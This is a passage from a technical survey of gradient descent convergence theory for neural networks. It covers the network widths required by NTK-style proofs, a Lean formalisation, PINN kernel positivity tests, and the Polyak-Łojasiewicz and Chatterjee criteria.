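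at every time t. This is a quarter of the rate for a kernel that stays exactly at its limit. The proof gives up half of λ_0 to the randomness of the initial K and half of the remainder to the drift of K during training. The smallest eigenvalue therefore stays above λ_0/4, and the squared residual shrinks at twice that rate.

Zhu also proved that the gradient flow exists and is unique, which most papers assume. The gradient contains products of weights, and a differential equation with such terms need not have a solution for all time. Zhu solved a modified equation that does have one, then showed that the solution stays in the region where the two equations agree.

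Much of the work was formalising standard mathematics that Lean's library lacked. For example, the bound on the randomness of K relies on a concavity theorem by Lieb, which Zhu had to formalise first. *Applied Random Matrix Theory* (2026) ranks this theorem among the "crown jewels of matrix analysis". Zhu produced the whole development, about 76,600 lines, with AI assistance.

Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses, but not that the hypotheses are reasonable. The version Zhu first submitted for review assumed the bound on each neuron's movement, which is half of the circular argument at the heart of the proof, so Lean had not checked the hard part. The final version proves this bound.

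The one remaining assumption about the data is that λ_0 is positive, and this can fail. If every weight and bias starts at zero, the limit kernel for tanh is the matrix of inner products between the inputs, which is singular whenever there are more inputs than input dimensions. The no-parallel-inputs condition from the ReLU case also guarantees that λ_0 is positive for tanh with Gaussian weights and no biases, but Zhu did not formalise that result.

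### The widths

Zhu evaluated the thresholds for tanh with Gaussian starting weights, zero biases, labels of size 1, δ = 0.01 and random inputs on the unit sphere. The values of λ_0 are numerical estimates from ten draws of the inputs, and the widths correspond to the median and smallest estimates.

| | 16 inputs in 8 dimensions | 32 inputs in 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| λ_0 | 0.048 to 0.066 | 0.054 to 0.086 |
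| Width for the initial K to be close to its limit | 1.8 to 2.7 × 10⁸ | 3.9 to 9.0 × 10⁸ |
| Width for K to stay there during training | 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The network must satisfy both conditions, so the last row gives the required width. Storing the weights of the smallest of these networks at four bytes each would take about 90 petabytes, though it only has to fit 16 numbers. A network with two neurons has 18 trainable weights, which is already more than the number of values to fit.

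The definitions in Zhu's code show where the figure comes from. With these settings, no neuron moves further than 12n/(λ_0√m). Each entry of K changes by at most 14 times that distance, and the smallest eigenvalue by at most n times the change in an entry. The total, 168n²/(λ_0√m), has to stay below λ_0/4. The two conditions on the width then come to roughly

- √m > 49 n/λ_0 for the initial K, when n = 16, and
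- √m > 672 n²/λ_0² for the drift.

Both errors shrink as 1/√m, but the drift has an extra factor of n/λ_0 because the distance each neuron travels grows as n/λ_0, as in the ReLU proof. For 16 inputs, n/λ_0 is about 270, and the constants multiply it by 14. Solving for m squares the product, so the drift threshold is more than ten million times the other threshold.

The drift threshold grows as n⁴/λ_0⁴, compared with n⁶/λ_0⁴ for the ReLU proof of Du and colleagues. With a smooth activation, moving the weights slightly changes every entry of K only slightly, so the proof need not count neurons that switch on or off. Zhu's failure probability δ also enters only through a logarithm. The fourth power comes from this method, and proofs by other methods need far less width.

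### A variance bound that was too generous

The estimate for the initial K uses the matrix Bernstein inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random matrices is likely to be from its mean. The inequality requires a bound v on the variance of the sum. The usual choice of v is the number of matrices times the square of the largest size any one of them can have, which treats every neuron as if it were as extreme as possible and aligned with all the others. The norm of the summed second moments is a sharper choice, also given in textbooks.

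In Zhu's Lean version the user supplies v, and this showed how loose the usual choice is. In units that do not depend on the width, the usual choice gives v = 1,024 for 16 inputs and 4,096 for 32, while the sharper one has medians of about 20 and 34. To keep K within 0.3 of its mean, the sharper choice requires a median of 8,903 neurons instead of 400,108 for 16 inputs, and 16,797 instead of 1,724,321 for 32. Lean certifies that the sharper bound is valid and never worse, but the savings are simulation estimates.

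But a tolerance of 0.3 is several times λ_0, so at these widths the smallest eigenvalue could still be zero. The proof needs a tolerance of about λ_0/2. At that tolerance, with 16 inputs, the sharper bound requires 0.55 to 1.4 million neurons and the usual one requires 33 to 61 million. Zhu has not yet built the sharper bound into the main theorem, and doing so would not change the required width, because the drift condition determines it.

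### How to measure the distance the weights travel

Lee and colleagues proved that a wide network stays within order 1/√m of its linearisation. A common way to prove such a bound is to multiply the largest second derivative of the output by half the squared distance the weights travel. Both factors depend on how one measures distance, which informal proofs rarely specify.

If distance means the largest movement of any one neuron, a distance of 1 allows all m neurons to move by 1 at once. For a unit input, each contributes up to 2/√m to the second derivative, for a total of up to 2√m. If the distance travelled is of order 1, the error bound then grows with the width when it should shrink. A Euclidean distance of 1 means that the neurons' squared movements sum to 1, so the second derivative is of order 1/√m. The total movement also has a bound that does not depend on the width, so the error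 is of order 1/√m, as expected.

Zhu's conclusion that the first way of measuring cannot give the right error is too strong. Zhu's own theorem bounds the movement of each neuron by order 1/√m, and √m times the square of 1/√m is again 1/√m. The argument fails when it combines a second derivative measured neuron by neuron with a movement bound of order 1.

One lemma in the formal development is an example of the problem this can cause. It assumes that the second derivative, in the neuron-by-neuron measure, is at most a constant divided by √m. Lean accepted the lemma, which is correct, but for tanh no constant independent of the width satisfies the assumption.

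### Certificates for networks that solve differential equations

Zhu had to assume that λ_0 is positive. This assumption is harder to judge for physics-informed networks, which train to satisfy a differential equation at chosen points along with its boundary conditions, because the rows of K no longer correspond to labelled inputs. One row may correspond to the equation −u″ = f at some point and another to the value of u at an endpoint. If every constraint is linear in the network's output u, the residual equation dr/dt = −Kr still holds, and K contains the inner products between the gradients of the constraints.

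Lyu (2026), in *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs*, shows that the limit kernel K is positive definite exactly when no constraint is a linear combination of the others, which can be checked before training. In outline, if K has a zero eigenvalue, some linear combination of the constraints vanishes on almost every random neuron. Because the activation is analytic, this combination vanishes on every neuron. Sums of neurons can approximate any function, so it vanishes on all functions, and the constraints are linearly dependent.

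When each constraint involves a single point, constraints at different points never conflict, so the check can be done one point at a time with a few lines of linear algebra. Each constraint at a point gives a row of coefficients, with one column for the value of u and one for each derivative, and the rows must be linearly independent. The constraints u(0) + u′(0) and u(0) − u′(0) give the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose determinant is −2, so they pass. A heat-equation problem fails if it samples the corner where the initial condition meets the boundary condition and imposes u from both, because the same row then appears twice.

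Constraints that are integrals over the domain need to be tested together. Applying them all to the polynomials 1, x, x² and so on, up to some power, gives a matrix, and if it has full row rank, K is positive definite. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because a higher power might separate the constraints and there is no known bound on the power needed. When the loss evaluates its integrals by a fixed numerical rule, a finite matrix is enough to determine whether K is positive definite.

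The equivalence requires an analytic activation that is not a polynomial, a bias term, and random starting weights drawn from a bounded range. Tanh with uniform weights meets these conditions, but ReLU and Gaussian weights do not. The equivalence also does not cover equations with nonlinear terms such as u·u′, though one can solve a sequence of linear approximations instead. If a design fails, training can still reach zero loss when the targets obey the same linear relation as the constraints. Otherwise the loss levels off above zero. In Lyu's test it settled at 0.0625, as predicted.

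For a certified design, the theorem guarantees that under gradient descent with finite steps, the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above λ_0/2 and each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλ_0. Lyu calculated the widths the theorem requires for eleven designs, four of which are below. These figures are slightly too low because Lyu estimated the theorem's constants from samples.

| Equation | n | λ_0 | Width for the initial K | Width for the drift of K |
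|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic, variable coefficients, 2D | 13 | 5.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁶ | 9.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Poisson, 1D | 7 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Heat, 1D | 17 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁸ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Biharmonic, 2D | 21 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 4.5 × 10³¹ |

The drift dominates here too, in all eleven designs. Lyu's threshold grows as 1/λ_0³ rather than Zhu's 1/λ_0⁴ because Lyu tracks the matrix of gradients J instead of K = JJ^T, but the eigenvalues here are so small that the widths are still larger than Zhu's. The biharmonic equation needs more than ten million times the width of the heat equation, even though its λ_0 is slightly larger, because it involves fourth derivatives of u, which make the gradients large and quick to change.

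Lyu then trained the eleven designs at seven widths from 4 to 16,384, with ten random starts each. The loss fell in all 770 runs. The smallest eigenvalue stayed above half its reference value at every checkpoint in 17 of 110 runs at width 16 and in all 110 at width 256. The median drift of K over 3,000 steps was 61 per cent at width 16, 4.8 per cent at 256 and 0.09 per cent at 16,384. The drift fell roughly as 1/m, much faster than the 1/√m in the proofs, which accounts for some of the gap between the theorem and the experiment.

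Training can be slow even when the constraints pass the test. Lyu took pairs of independent constraints and replaced the second in each pair with a mixture of the two that was nearly a copy of the first. Every mixture kept full rank, but when only one part in a hundred of the original second constraint remained, the median loss after 3,000 steps at width 16,384 was still between 17 and 93 per cent of its starting value, depending on the type of constraint.

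The rank test does not give a lower bound on λ_0. Jin and Wu (2026), in *On the Extreme Eigenvalues of the Gram Matrix in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, derive explicit bounds for the Poisson equation, for networks without biases whose activation is a power of the ReLU. Their lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue requires at least three dimensions and a minimum distance between sample points. It cannot be used directly in Lyu's theorem, because Jin and Wu assume Gaussian starting weights and the theorem requires bounded ones. Even a better bound on λ_0 would not make the theorem apply to the trained networks, since at width 16,384, with Lyu's constants, λ_0 would have to exceed the largest eigenvalue of the limit kernel in all eleven designs.

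## Deep networks with one layer as wide as the data set

Du and colleagues and Zhu calculated widths for networks with one hidden layer, but the first theorems for deeper networks required far greater widths. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song proved in 2019 that gradient descent drives the training error of a deep ReLU network to zero exponentially fast if every hidden layer has a width of order n²⁴H¹², and Zou and Gu reduced this to n⁸H¹² in the same year. *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Noy, Xu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that, at the smaller width, a network with 1,001 layers would need about 10¹⁷² parameters to fit ImageNet, while the largest network reported at the time had about 10¹¹. For smooth activations, Du, Lee and colleagues needed a width of order n⁴ and Huang and Yau n³, but both widths include a factor that grows exponentially with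 depth.

These theorems all require every hidden layer to be wide, but image classifiers are usually wide near the input and narrow towards the output. Nguyen and Mondelli (2020), in *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer*, proved exponential convergence for networks of that shape with a single layer of width n.

### Why the gradient cannot vanish

In Nguyen and Mondelli's network, the first hidden layer has at least n neurons. The second can have any width, and no later layer may be wider than the one before it. Gradient descent trains all the layers. The activation must be smooth, with a slope between a constant γ > 0 and 1. One example is a ReLU whose slope for negative inputs is γ instead of zero, with the kink rounded off.

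The weight matrices are W_1, …, W_{H+1}, and the feature matrix F contains the outputs of the first hidden layer, with one row per training example. The argument uses only the gradient for W_2. Backpropagation carries the residuals at the output back through the layers. At the second hidden layer, this gives a matrix E with n rows, one per example, whose entries are the derivatives of the loss with respect to each neuron's input. The gradient for W_2 is F^T E.

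F has n rows and at least n columns. If its rows are linearly independent, its smallest singular value σ_min(F) is positive, and multiplying a vector by F^T scales its norm by at least σ_min(F). So the norm of the gradient is at least σ_min(F) times the norm of E. The proof needs n neurons only for this step. With fewer, the rows of F would be dependent, and the gradient would be zero for some nonzero E.

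It remains to show that E is not small. Each step of backpropagation multiplies an example's error vector by a weight matrix and by the slopes of the activation. The slopes are at least γ. Because the layers narrow towards the output, each step backwards takes the error vector into a space of the same or a higher dimension, so a weight matrix of full rank cannot turn a nonzero error into zero. It shrinks the error by at most its smallest singular value. If a layer were wider than the one before it, backpropagation would squeeze the error into fewer dimensions and could lose it. Putting the steps together gives

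‖∇L‖ ≥ σ_min(F) · γ^(H−1) · σ_min(W_3) ⋯ σ_min(W_{H+1}) · ‖r‖.

Since ‖∇L‖² = r^T K r and the inequality holds for every residual, it also gives a lower bound on λ_min(K). This bound stays positive however far K moves from its initial value, as long as these H singular values stay positive. K does not approach a fixed limit kernel as the first layer widens, because the few random weights of a narrow layer do not average out. The inequality also shows that any point with zero gradient has zero training error if F and the matrices W_3, …, W_{H+1} have full rank there.

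The rest of the proof follows the pattern that Du and colleagues used. If the network starts well, the weights never travel far enough to halve any of the H smallest singular values. Each step then multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηα, where

α = 4^(−H) · γ^(2(H−1)) · σ_min(F)² · σ_min(W_3)² ⋯ σ_min(W_{H+1})²,

with all singular values taken at the start. The factor 4^(−H) is the price of letting each of them halve. With five hidden layers and γ = ½, the first two factors come to 1/262,144, so the guaranteed rate falls quickly with depth unless large weights in the later layers make up for it.

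A ReLU has γ = 0, which makes the bound vacuous. An inactive neuron passes no error back, and Nguyen and Mondelli considered this a more serious obstacle than the ReLU's kink at zero.

### What an ordinary starting point costs

"Starts well" means that σ_min(F)² is large compared with the product of the initial residual, the size of the inputs and the size of the weights. Nguyen and Mondelli achieve this with only n neurons in the wide layer. They draw W_1 at random, set W_2 to zero, and make each later matrix c times the identity matrix, padded with zeros where the widths differ. The network then outputs zero, so the initial residual depends only on the labels. As c grows, the first two layers need to move less to change the output by the required amount, and for large enough c the conditions hold. In effect this is lazy training again, but the movement is small because the later weights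 are large, whereas earlier proofs relied on width.

LeCun's initialisation, which is more common, draws each weight from a Gaussian with variance one over the number of inputs to its neuron. The required width then rises to order n². To see why, suppose the inputs have length √d, where d is their dimension, and the labels are bounded. Let m be the width of the first layer.

- The left-hand side, σ_min(F)², is at least about mλ_*/4. Here λ_* is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries E[σ(w·x_i) σ(w·x_j)], the average product of one random neuron's outputs on two examples.
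- On the right, the table of inputs has size √(nd), the residual has size of order √n, and W_1 has norm of order √(m/d). Their product is n√m.

So mλ_* must exceed a multiple of n√m, which means m must exceed a multiple of n²/λ_*². The multiple grows exponentially with depth. Nguyen and Mondelli also proved that λ_* stays above a constant for random inputs if n grows no faster than a fixed power of d.

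CIFAR10 has n = 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, so a first layer of width n has about 154 million weights. A first layer of width n² would have 2.5 billion neurons and nearly 8 trillion weights, even with the constant set to 1. The Inception network of Zhang and colleagues memorised random labels for the same images with 1.6 million parameters in total.

### ReLU networks with the wide layer at the end

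Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, showed that moving the wide layer from the start of the network to the end avoids the problem with ReLU. When Du and colleagues trained both layers, they dropped the part of K that comes from the output weights, since including it cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue. Nguyen kept only that part, which equals FF^T, where F now holds the outputs of the last hidden layer.

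This removes the hardest part of the earlier ReLU proofs, which was counting the neurons that switch on or off. FF^T depends on the neurons' outputs but not on their slopes, and a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the proof only has to bound how far F moves.

A gradient step changes the features and the output weights together. Nguyen separated the two changes by considering the output that the new output weights would give with the old features. Going from the old output to this intermediate one is a gradient step of linear regression on fixed features, which reduces the loss by a definite fraction if F has rank n. The change in the features adds an error term, which conditions on the starting point keep small. If σ is the smallest singular value of F at the start, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ησ²/8.

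The required width of the last hidden layer depends on how training starts:

- **n neurons** are enough if the output weights start at zero and the earlier weights are random but scaled up by a large factor. The other layers can have constant width.
- **Order n²** is enough for a two-layer network with LeCun's initialisation and random data.
- **Order n³** is the headline figure for deep networks with random data and output weights that start smaller than usual. The full requirement is n³ times the cube of the input dimension, or of the width of the other layers if that is larger. For CIFAR10 it comes to about 4 × 10²⁴ neurons, so "cubic" is a fair description only when the inputs have very few dimensions compared with n.

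For two-layer networks, Polaczyk and Cyranka (2022), in *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of SGD for Shallow Neural Networks*, lowered the required width from n² to n^1.25, again for random data and LeCun's initialisation. They used the same feature matrix but bounded its movement more carefully, through the integral over time of the square root of the loss. Their theorem also covers gradients computed on small batches, but it requires a "small enough" step size without giving a value.

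### The floor: n parameters

A proof that relies on one feature matrix F needs a layer of width at least n, because F has one column per neuron and FF^T is singular when F has fewer than n columns.

Counting parameters gives a minimum width well below n. The rank of K cannot exceed the number of parameters p, so a network with p < n has λ_min(K) = 0 at every setting of the weights, and no argument based on λ_min can work. No other argument could give a guarantee for all labels either, since p adjustable numbers cannot in general match n arbitrary ones. (Labels with some structure can be easier to fit, and so can classification, where each output only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold.) Two neighbouring layers of width m have m² weights between them, so p can reach n with layers of only about √n neurons, which is 224 for CIFAR10.

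Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022) proved in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* that this is enough, up to logarithmic factors, for deep networks with smooth activations. They used the part of K that comes from the weights between the last two hidden layers. On one example, their gradient consists of every product of an entry of the feature vector that these weights multiply and an entry of the error vector from backpropagation. If both vectors have √n entries, there are n products.

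Multiplying features by errors can raise the rank, as an example with two layers of two neurons shows. Suppose the feature vectors of four examples are (1,0), (1,0), (0,1), (0,1) and their error vectors are (1,0), (0,1), (1,0), (0,1). The feature matrix and the error matrix each have rank 2, because each contains only two different vectors. But the rows of products are (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1), which have rank 4, so this part of K is the identity matrix.

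In a real network the vectors are random and much less regular than this, and most of the proof shows that their averages can be subtracted without losing the lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue. For this step, Bombari and colleagues need independent random inputs from a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. They also require each layer to be at most a constant factor wider than the one before, counting the input as a layer, so the input dimension must be at least of order √n.

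The number of weights between the last two hidden layers must grow faster than n(log n)⁸, and for n = 50,000 the factor (log n)⁸ is about 190 million. Taken at face value, with natural logarithms, this condition would require two layers of about three million neurons each, or about 60n. The required width falls below n only for data sets of more than about 200 billion examples. The large logarithmic factor is probably a weakness of the proof. When Bombari and colleagues trained four-layer ReLU networks on random data with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, the final loss dropped from 1 to 0 once the widths reached order √n.

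A well-conditioned K at the start does not guarantee convergence, and this training theorem also requires a special starting point. The neurons of the last hidden layer come in cancelling pairs, as in Zhu's theorem, and the variance of the output weights is d³n² times its usual value. For CIFAR10 that factor is about 7 × 10¹⁹, so a typical output weight starts more than eight billion times larger than usual. With output weights this large, the other weights hardly need to change, so K stays well conditioned. If the layers are about as wide as the input, each step at the largest step size the theorem allows removes a fraction of order 1/n of the loss.

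The inputs need not be random if the network is wider. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) gives a positive lower bound on λ_min(K) at initialisation for deep ReLU networks and any inputs on the sphere that are at least a distance δ apart. The bound requires on the order of nd³/δ⁴ neurons in the first layer, and the result does not cover training.

### Logarithmic width in very high dimension

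The floor is a number of parameters, so a network with high-dimensional inputs could reach it with very few neurons. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 4 log(n/ε) neurons converges to zero training error under gradient flow with probability at least 1 − ε. For 50,000 examples and ε = 0.01, this is 62 neurons.

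Dana and colleagues assume that the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, so training on one example hardly affects the others. The loss then keeps falling as long as every example has at least one active neuron. For a given example, a random neuron has probability ¼ of being active and having an output weight of the same sign as the label. With m neurons, the chance that some example has no such neuron is at most n(¾)^m, which is below ε once m exceeds about 3.5 log(n/ε). Dana and colleagues showed that an example that starts with such a neuron always keeps at least one active neuron. The loss, averaged over the examples, falls at a rate of at least order 1/n. The result holds at any scale of the starting weights, so it does not depend on lazy training.

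Random inputs are close enough to perpendicular when d is at least of order n². With the constant set to 1, images of 3,072 numbers would satisfy this for up to about 55 examples. The number of parameters, of order n² log n, is also far above the minimum. Each output weight must start at least as large as the length of its neuron's input weight vector, which PyTorch's default initialisation does not ensure. Dana and colleagues describe a case where training fails without this condition.

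### The widths side by side

The table below gives widths up to constants and logarithmic factors. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi reached n² for two-layer networks with smooth activations by tracking J instead of K. Gulcu (2019), in *Stronger Convergence Results for Deep Residual Networks*, obtained width n at any depth, but assumed that J has full rank, which most other papers prove. Noy and colleagues needed only n²H, but for a substitute network in which a separate, untrained random network determines which neurons are active. After training, they can convert the substitute into a ReLU network with the same outputs on the training set, but the theorem does not cover gradient descent on that ReLU network. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, add noise to gradient flow, and their loss stops falling before it reaches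 zero.

| Paper | Year | Network | Activation | Width | Layers trained | Special start or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 2018 | two-layer | ReLU | n⁶/λ_0⁴ | first | no two inputs parallel |
| Allen-Zhu, Li and Song | 2019 | deep | ReLU | n²⁴H¹², every layer | all but first and last | separated inputs |
| Zou and Gu | 2019 | deep | ReLU | n⁸H¹², every layer | all but first and last | separated inputs |
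| Du, Lee and colleagues | 2019 | deep | smooth | n⁴ × exponential in H, every layer | all | limit kernel with λ_0 > 0 |
| Song and Yang | 2019 | two-layer | ReLU | n⁴/λ_0⁴ | first | λ_0 > 0 |
| Gulcu | 2019 | residual | smooth | n, every layer | all but last | J assumed to have full rank |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | 2020 | two-layer | smooth | n²/λ_0² | first | λ_0 > 0 |
| Nguyen and Mondelli | 2020 | deep, narrowing | smooth, slope ≥ γ | n, first hidden layer | all | W_2 near zero, later weights large |
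| Nguyen and Mondelli | 2020 | deep, narrowing | smooth, slope ≥ γ | n², first hidden layer | all | random data |
| Nguyen | 2021 | deep | ReLU | n, last hidden layer | all | zero output weights, earlier weights large |
| Nguyen | 2021 | two-layer | ReLU | n² | both | random data |
| Nguyen | 2021 | deep | ReLU | n³ × (input dimension or other widths)³, last hidden layer | all | small output weights, random data |
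| Noy and colleagues | 2021 | deep, fixed activation patterns | ReLU | n²H, every layer | all but first and last | separated inputs |
| Polaczyk and Cyranka | 2022 | two-layer | ReLU | n^1.25 | both | random data |
| Bombari and colleagues | 2022 | deep | smooth | √n | all | paired neurons, huge output weights, random data |
| Dana and colleagues | 2025 | two-layer | ReLU | log n | both | nearly perpendicular inputs, large output weights |
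| Tsipory and colleagues | 2026 | deep | smooth, bounded | n²/λ², every layer | all | added noise, loss does not reach zero |

In the table, every width of n or less for deep networks depends on a special starting point or an assumption about J. With a conventional start, the smallest width listed for a deep network to reach zero error is n², and that result requires a smooth activation and random data.

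Much less is known without any condition on the width. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, proved that gradient descent makes the gradient vanish for networks of any width and depth with smooth activations, from any starting weights and on any data. Their bound on the smallest squared gradient norm in T steps falls as 1/T^(1/L) for a network with L layers, so with five layers, reducing the bound tenfold takes 100,000 times as many steps. A vanishing gradient also does not guarantee zero training error. For example, the network f = a·b·x has zero gradient at a = b = 0, where its training error can be nonzero.

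*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) shows that if a network has one wide block, gradient descent from almost every starting point reaches the neighbourhood of a point with zero gradient. The result covers transformers, the networks behind language models. Every such point is a global minimum, except possibly those in a set of weights of measure zero. But the theorem does not rule out that gradient descent approaches a point in this set, and it does not guarantee that the loss falls exponentially to zero.

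## Networks of fixed width: conditions tested at the starting point

Mu and Klabjan guarantee only that the gradient vanishes, and the training error can still be large when it does. An inequality from 1963 rules this out wherever it holds, because it forces the gradient to be large whenever the error is large. The inequality does not involve the network's width. No ordinary network satisfies it at every setting of its weights, so the proofs below show that it holds on a ball around the starting point and that training never leaves the ball.

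### The PL condition

A loss L with smallest value L* satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz or PL condition with constant μ > 0 if

½‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μ (L(w) − L*)

for every w. Polyak published it in Russian in 1963 as an assumption under which gradient descent converges exponentially, and Łojasiewicz published a more general inequality in French in the same year. The name comes from Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, who showed that the old condition was weaker than most of the newer ones people were using for the same purpose, and that it gave a shorter proof.

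The proof also needs L to be β-smooth, which means that the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. The loss after a step from w to w′ then satisfies

L(w′) ≤ L(w) + ∇L(w) · (w′ − w) + (β/2)‖w′ − w‖².

For a step of gradient descent, w′ − w = −η∇L(w), and the right-hand side becomes L(w) − η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇L(w)‖². If η is at most 1/β, the bracket is at least ½, so the step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L(w)‖². By the PL condition this is at least ημ(L(w) − L*). Hence

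L(w′) − L* ≤ (1 − ημ)(L(w) − L*),

and the same factor applies at every later step.

The PL condition does not require convexity. The function x² + 3 sin²(x), an example from Karimi and colleagues, has a second derivative that ranges from −4 to 8, yet it satisfies the condition with μ = 1/32. With η = 1/8, each gradient descent step removes at least 1/256 of the remaining error. The condition also allows many minima, whereas strong convexity, the textbook assumption for exponential convergence, allows only one and so cannot hold for an overparameterised network.

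For the squared loss, ½‖∇L‖² = ½ r^T K r ≥ λ_min(K) L, so the loss satisfies the PL condition with constant μ and L* = 0 wherever λ_min(K) ≥ μ. The eigenvalue bounds in the earlier proofs are therefore PL conditions. Mu and Klabjan describe most proofs of zero training error as ways to show that such an inequality stays true along the path of gradient descent.

### Why a network cannot satisfy it everywhere

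Under the PL condition, every point with zero gradient is a global minimum. The two-weight network f = a·b·x violates this condition at the origin, as does any network without biases whose activation is zero at zero. When all the weights in such a network are zero, its output and all its gradients are zero, whatever the labels are.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, proved a sharper version. If K is singular at a point w, one can choose labels so that the residual at w is nonzero but K maps it to zero. The gradient is then zero at w but the loss is not, so no region containing w can satisfy the condition for all labels.

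They also estimated the dimension of the set of weights where K is singular. With p parameters and n examples, this set typically has dimension n − 1 inside a space of dimension p. For the two-weight network with one example, the dimension is zero, and the set is the single point at the origin. Adding parameters increases p but not the dimension of the set, so a random start is likely to be far from it. This is a counting heuristic, and symmetries in real networks can make the set larger.

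Convexity would not work as a local assumption either. The solutions of the two-weight network on the example x = 1, y = 1 form the curve ab = 1. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, but their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) has loss 0.16. Because the curve bends everywhere, the midpoint between two solutions has positive loss however close together they are. Liu and colleagues showed that, for this reason, the loss of an overparameterised system is generally non-convex around every solution, whereas models with fewer parameters than examples usually have isolated minima, with the loss convex in a small region around each.

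### Wide networks satisfy it on a ball

Gradient descent with an exponentially falling loss travels only a finite distance, so the inequality matters only within that distance of the start. Liu and colleagues made this precise. Let σ_max be the largest singular value of J on the ball, and let μ be the PL constant there, with L* replaced by zero. If the ball around the starting weights has radius

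R = 2σ_max ‖r(0)‖/μ,

then it contains a point with zero loss, and gradient descent with a small enough step size converges to such a point, multiplying the loss by at most 1 − ημ per step. One need not assume that a solution exists, because that is part of the conclusion.

The condition on the ball can be verified by bounding the second derivatives of the network's outputs. If these have norm at most h, moving a distance R changes each output's gradient by at most hR and the matrix J by at most √n·hR. Then K = JJ^T changes by at most 2σ_max√n·hR. If that is less than half the initial λ_min(K), the smallest eigenvalue stays above half its initial value everywhere in the ball.

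Width enters only through h. In a network with H hidden layers and a linear output, h is of order R^(3H)/√m, up to logarithms, so a wide enough network satisfies the PL condition on a ball of any fixed radius. The required width is of order nR^(6H+2)/λ², where λ is the initial λ_min(K) and R grows as 1/λ. For one hidden layer, the width therefore grows as the tenth power of 1/λ, compared with the fourth in the proof by Du and colleagues, and every further layer adds six more powers. The width can also grow faster than linearly in n, because σ_max and ‖r(0)‖ can each grow like √n, which makes R grow like n.

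The advantage of this argument is its generality. Liu and colleagues applied it to convolutional and residual networks, and to networks that pass their output through a final nonlinear function. With such a function, K can change substantially during training, however wide the network is. The function multiplies each row and column of K by its slope at the corresponding example. If every slope is at least ρ in absolute value, the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least ρ² times what it would be without the function. Convergence can therefore be exponential even when the kernel is not nearly constant.

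They also analysed networks with slightly too few parameters to fit the data. If the PL condition holds wherever the loss exceeds some ε, the loss falls exponentially until it reaches ε. The proof does not cover what happens below ε.

### Chatterjee's criterion

A more economical use of the ball leaves out width altogether. Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, a paper whose first version dates from 2022, considers any non-negative loss with two continuous derivatives. Take a ball of radius R around the starting weights w_0, and let α be the infimum of ‖∇L‖²/L over the points of the ball where L is not zero. If

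4L(w_0) < R²α,

then gradient flow stays inside the ball, converges to a point with zero loss, and satisfies L(t) ≤ e^(−αt) L(0).

As long as the flow is in the ball, dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² ≤ −αL, which gives the exponential decay. To bound the distance, follow the square root of the loss:

d√L/dt = −‖∇L‖²/(2√L) ≤ −(√α/2)‖∇L‖,

because ‖∇L‖ is at least √α·√L. The speed of the weights is ‖∇L‖, so each unit of distance travelled lowers √L by at least √α/2. Since √L starts at √L(w_0) and cannot go below zero, the whole path has length at most 2√(L(w_0)/α). The criterion is exactly the statement that this is less than R. The flow therefore never reaches the edge of the ball, and the decay continues for ever. (Chatterjee gets the same bound by a slightly longer route.)

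For the squared loss, α is at least twice the smallest value of λ_min(K) on the ball. Calling that value λ, the criterion holds whenever

‖r(0)‖ < R√λ,

and the weights travel at most ‖r(0)‖/√λ. For the two training examples with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5 and r = (1, 0), this bound is 1.41, compared with 2.45 for the cruder bound √λ_max/λ and a true distance of 1.15. The ball of Liu and colleagues has radius 4.9, though it also has to allow for finite steps.

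The two-weight network shows how far the criterion reaches. Its ratio ‖∇L‖²/L is 2(a² + b²), twice the squared distance from the origin. The best ball has a radius of half the distance from the starting point to the origin, and the criterion reduces to

|ab − 1| < (a² + b²)/4.

If the starting point has a = b, the criterion holds for a between 0.82 and 1.41. Gradient flow from a = b = 0.5 also reaches the solution, so the criterion, though sufficient, is not necessary.

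Chatterjee also proved a version for gradient descent, in which each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − (1 − ε)αη for a small ε. The largest step size it allows is of order 1/p, because the proof bounds the curvature by p times the largest second derivative. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) studies a different question but defines a counterpart of α for functions with kinks, which Chatterjee's theorems exclude.

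### Any width, if the inputs are linearly independent

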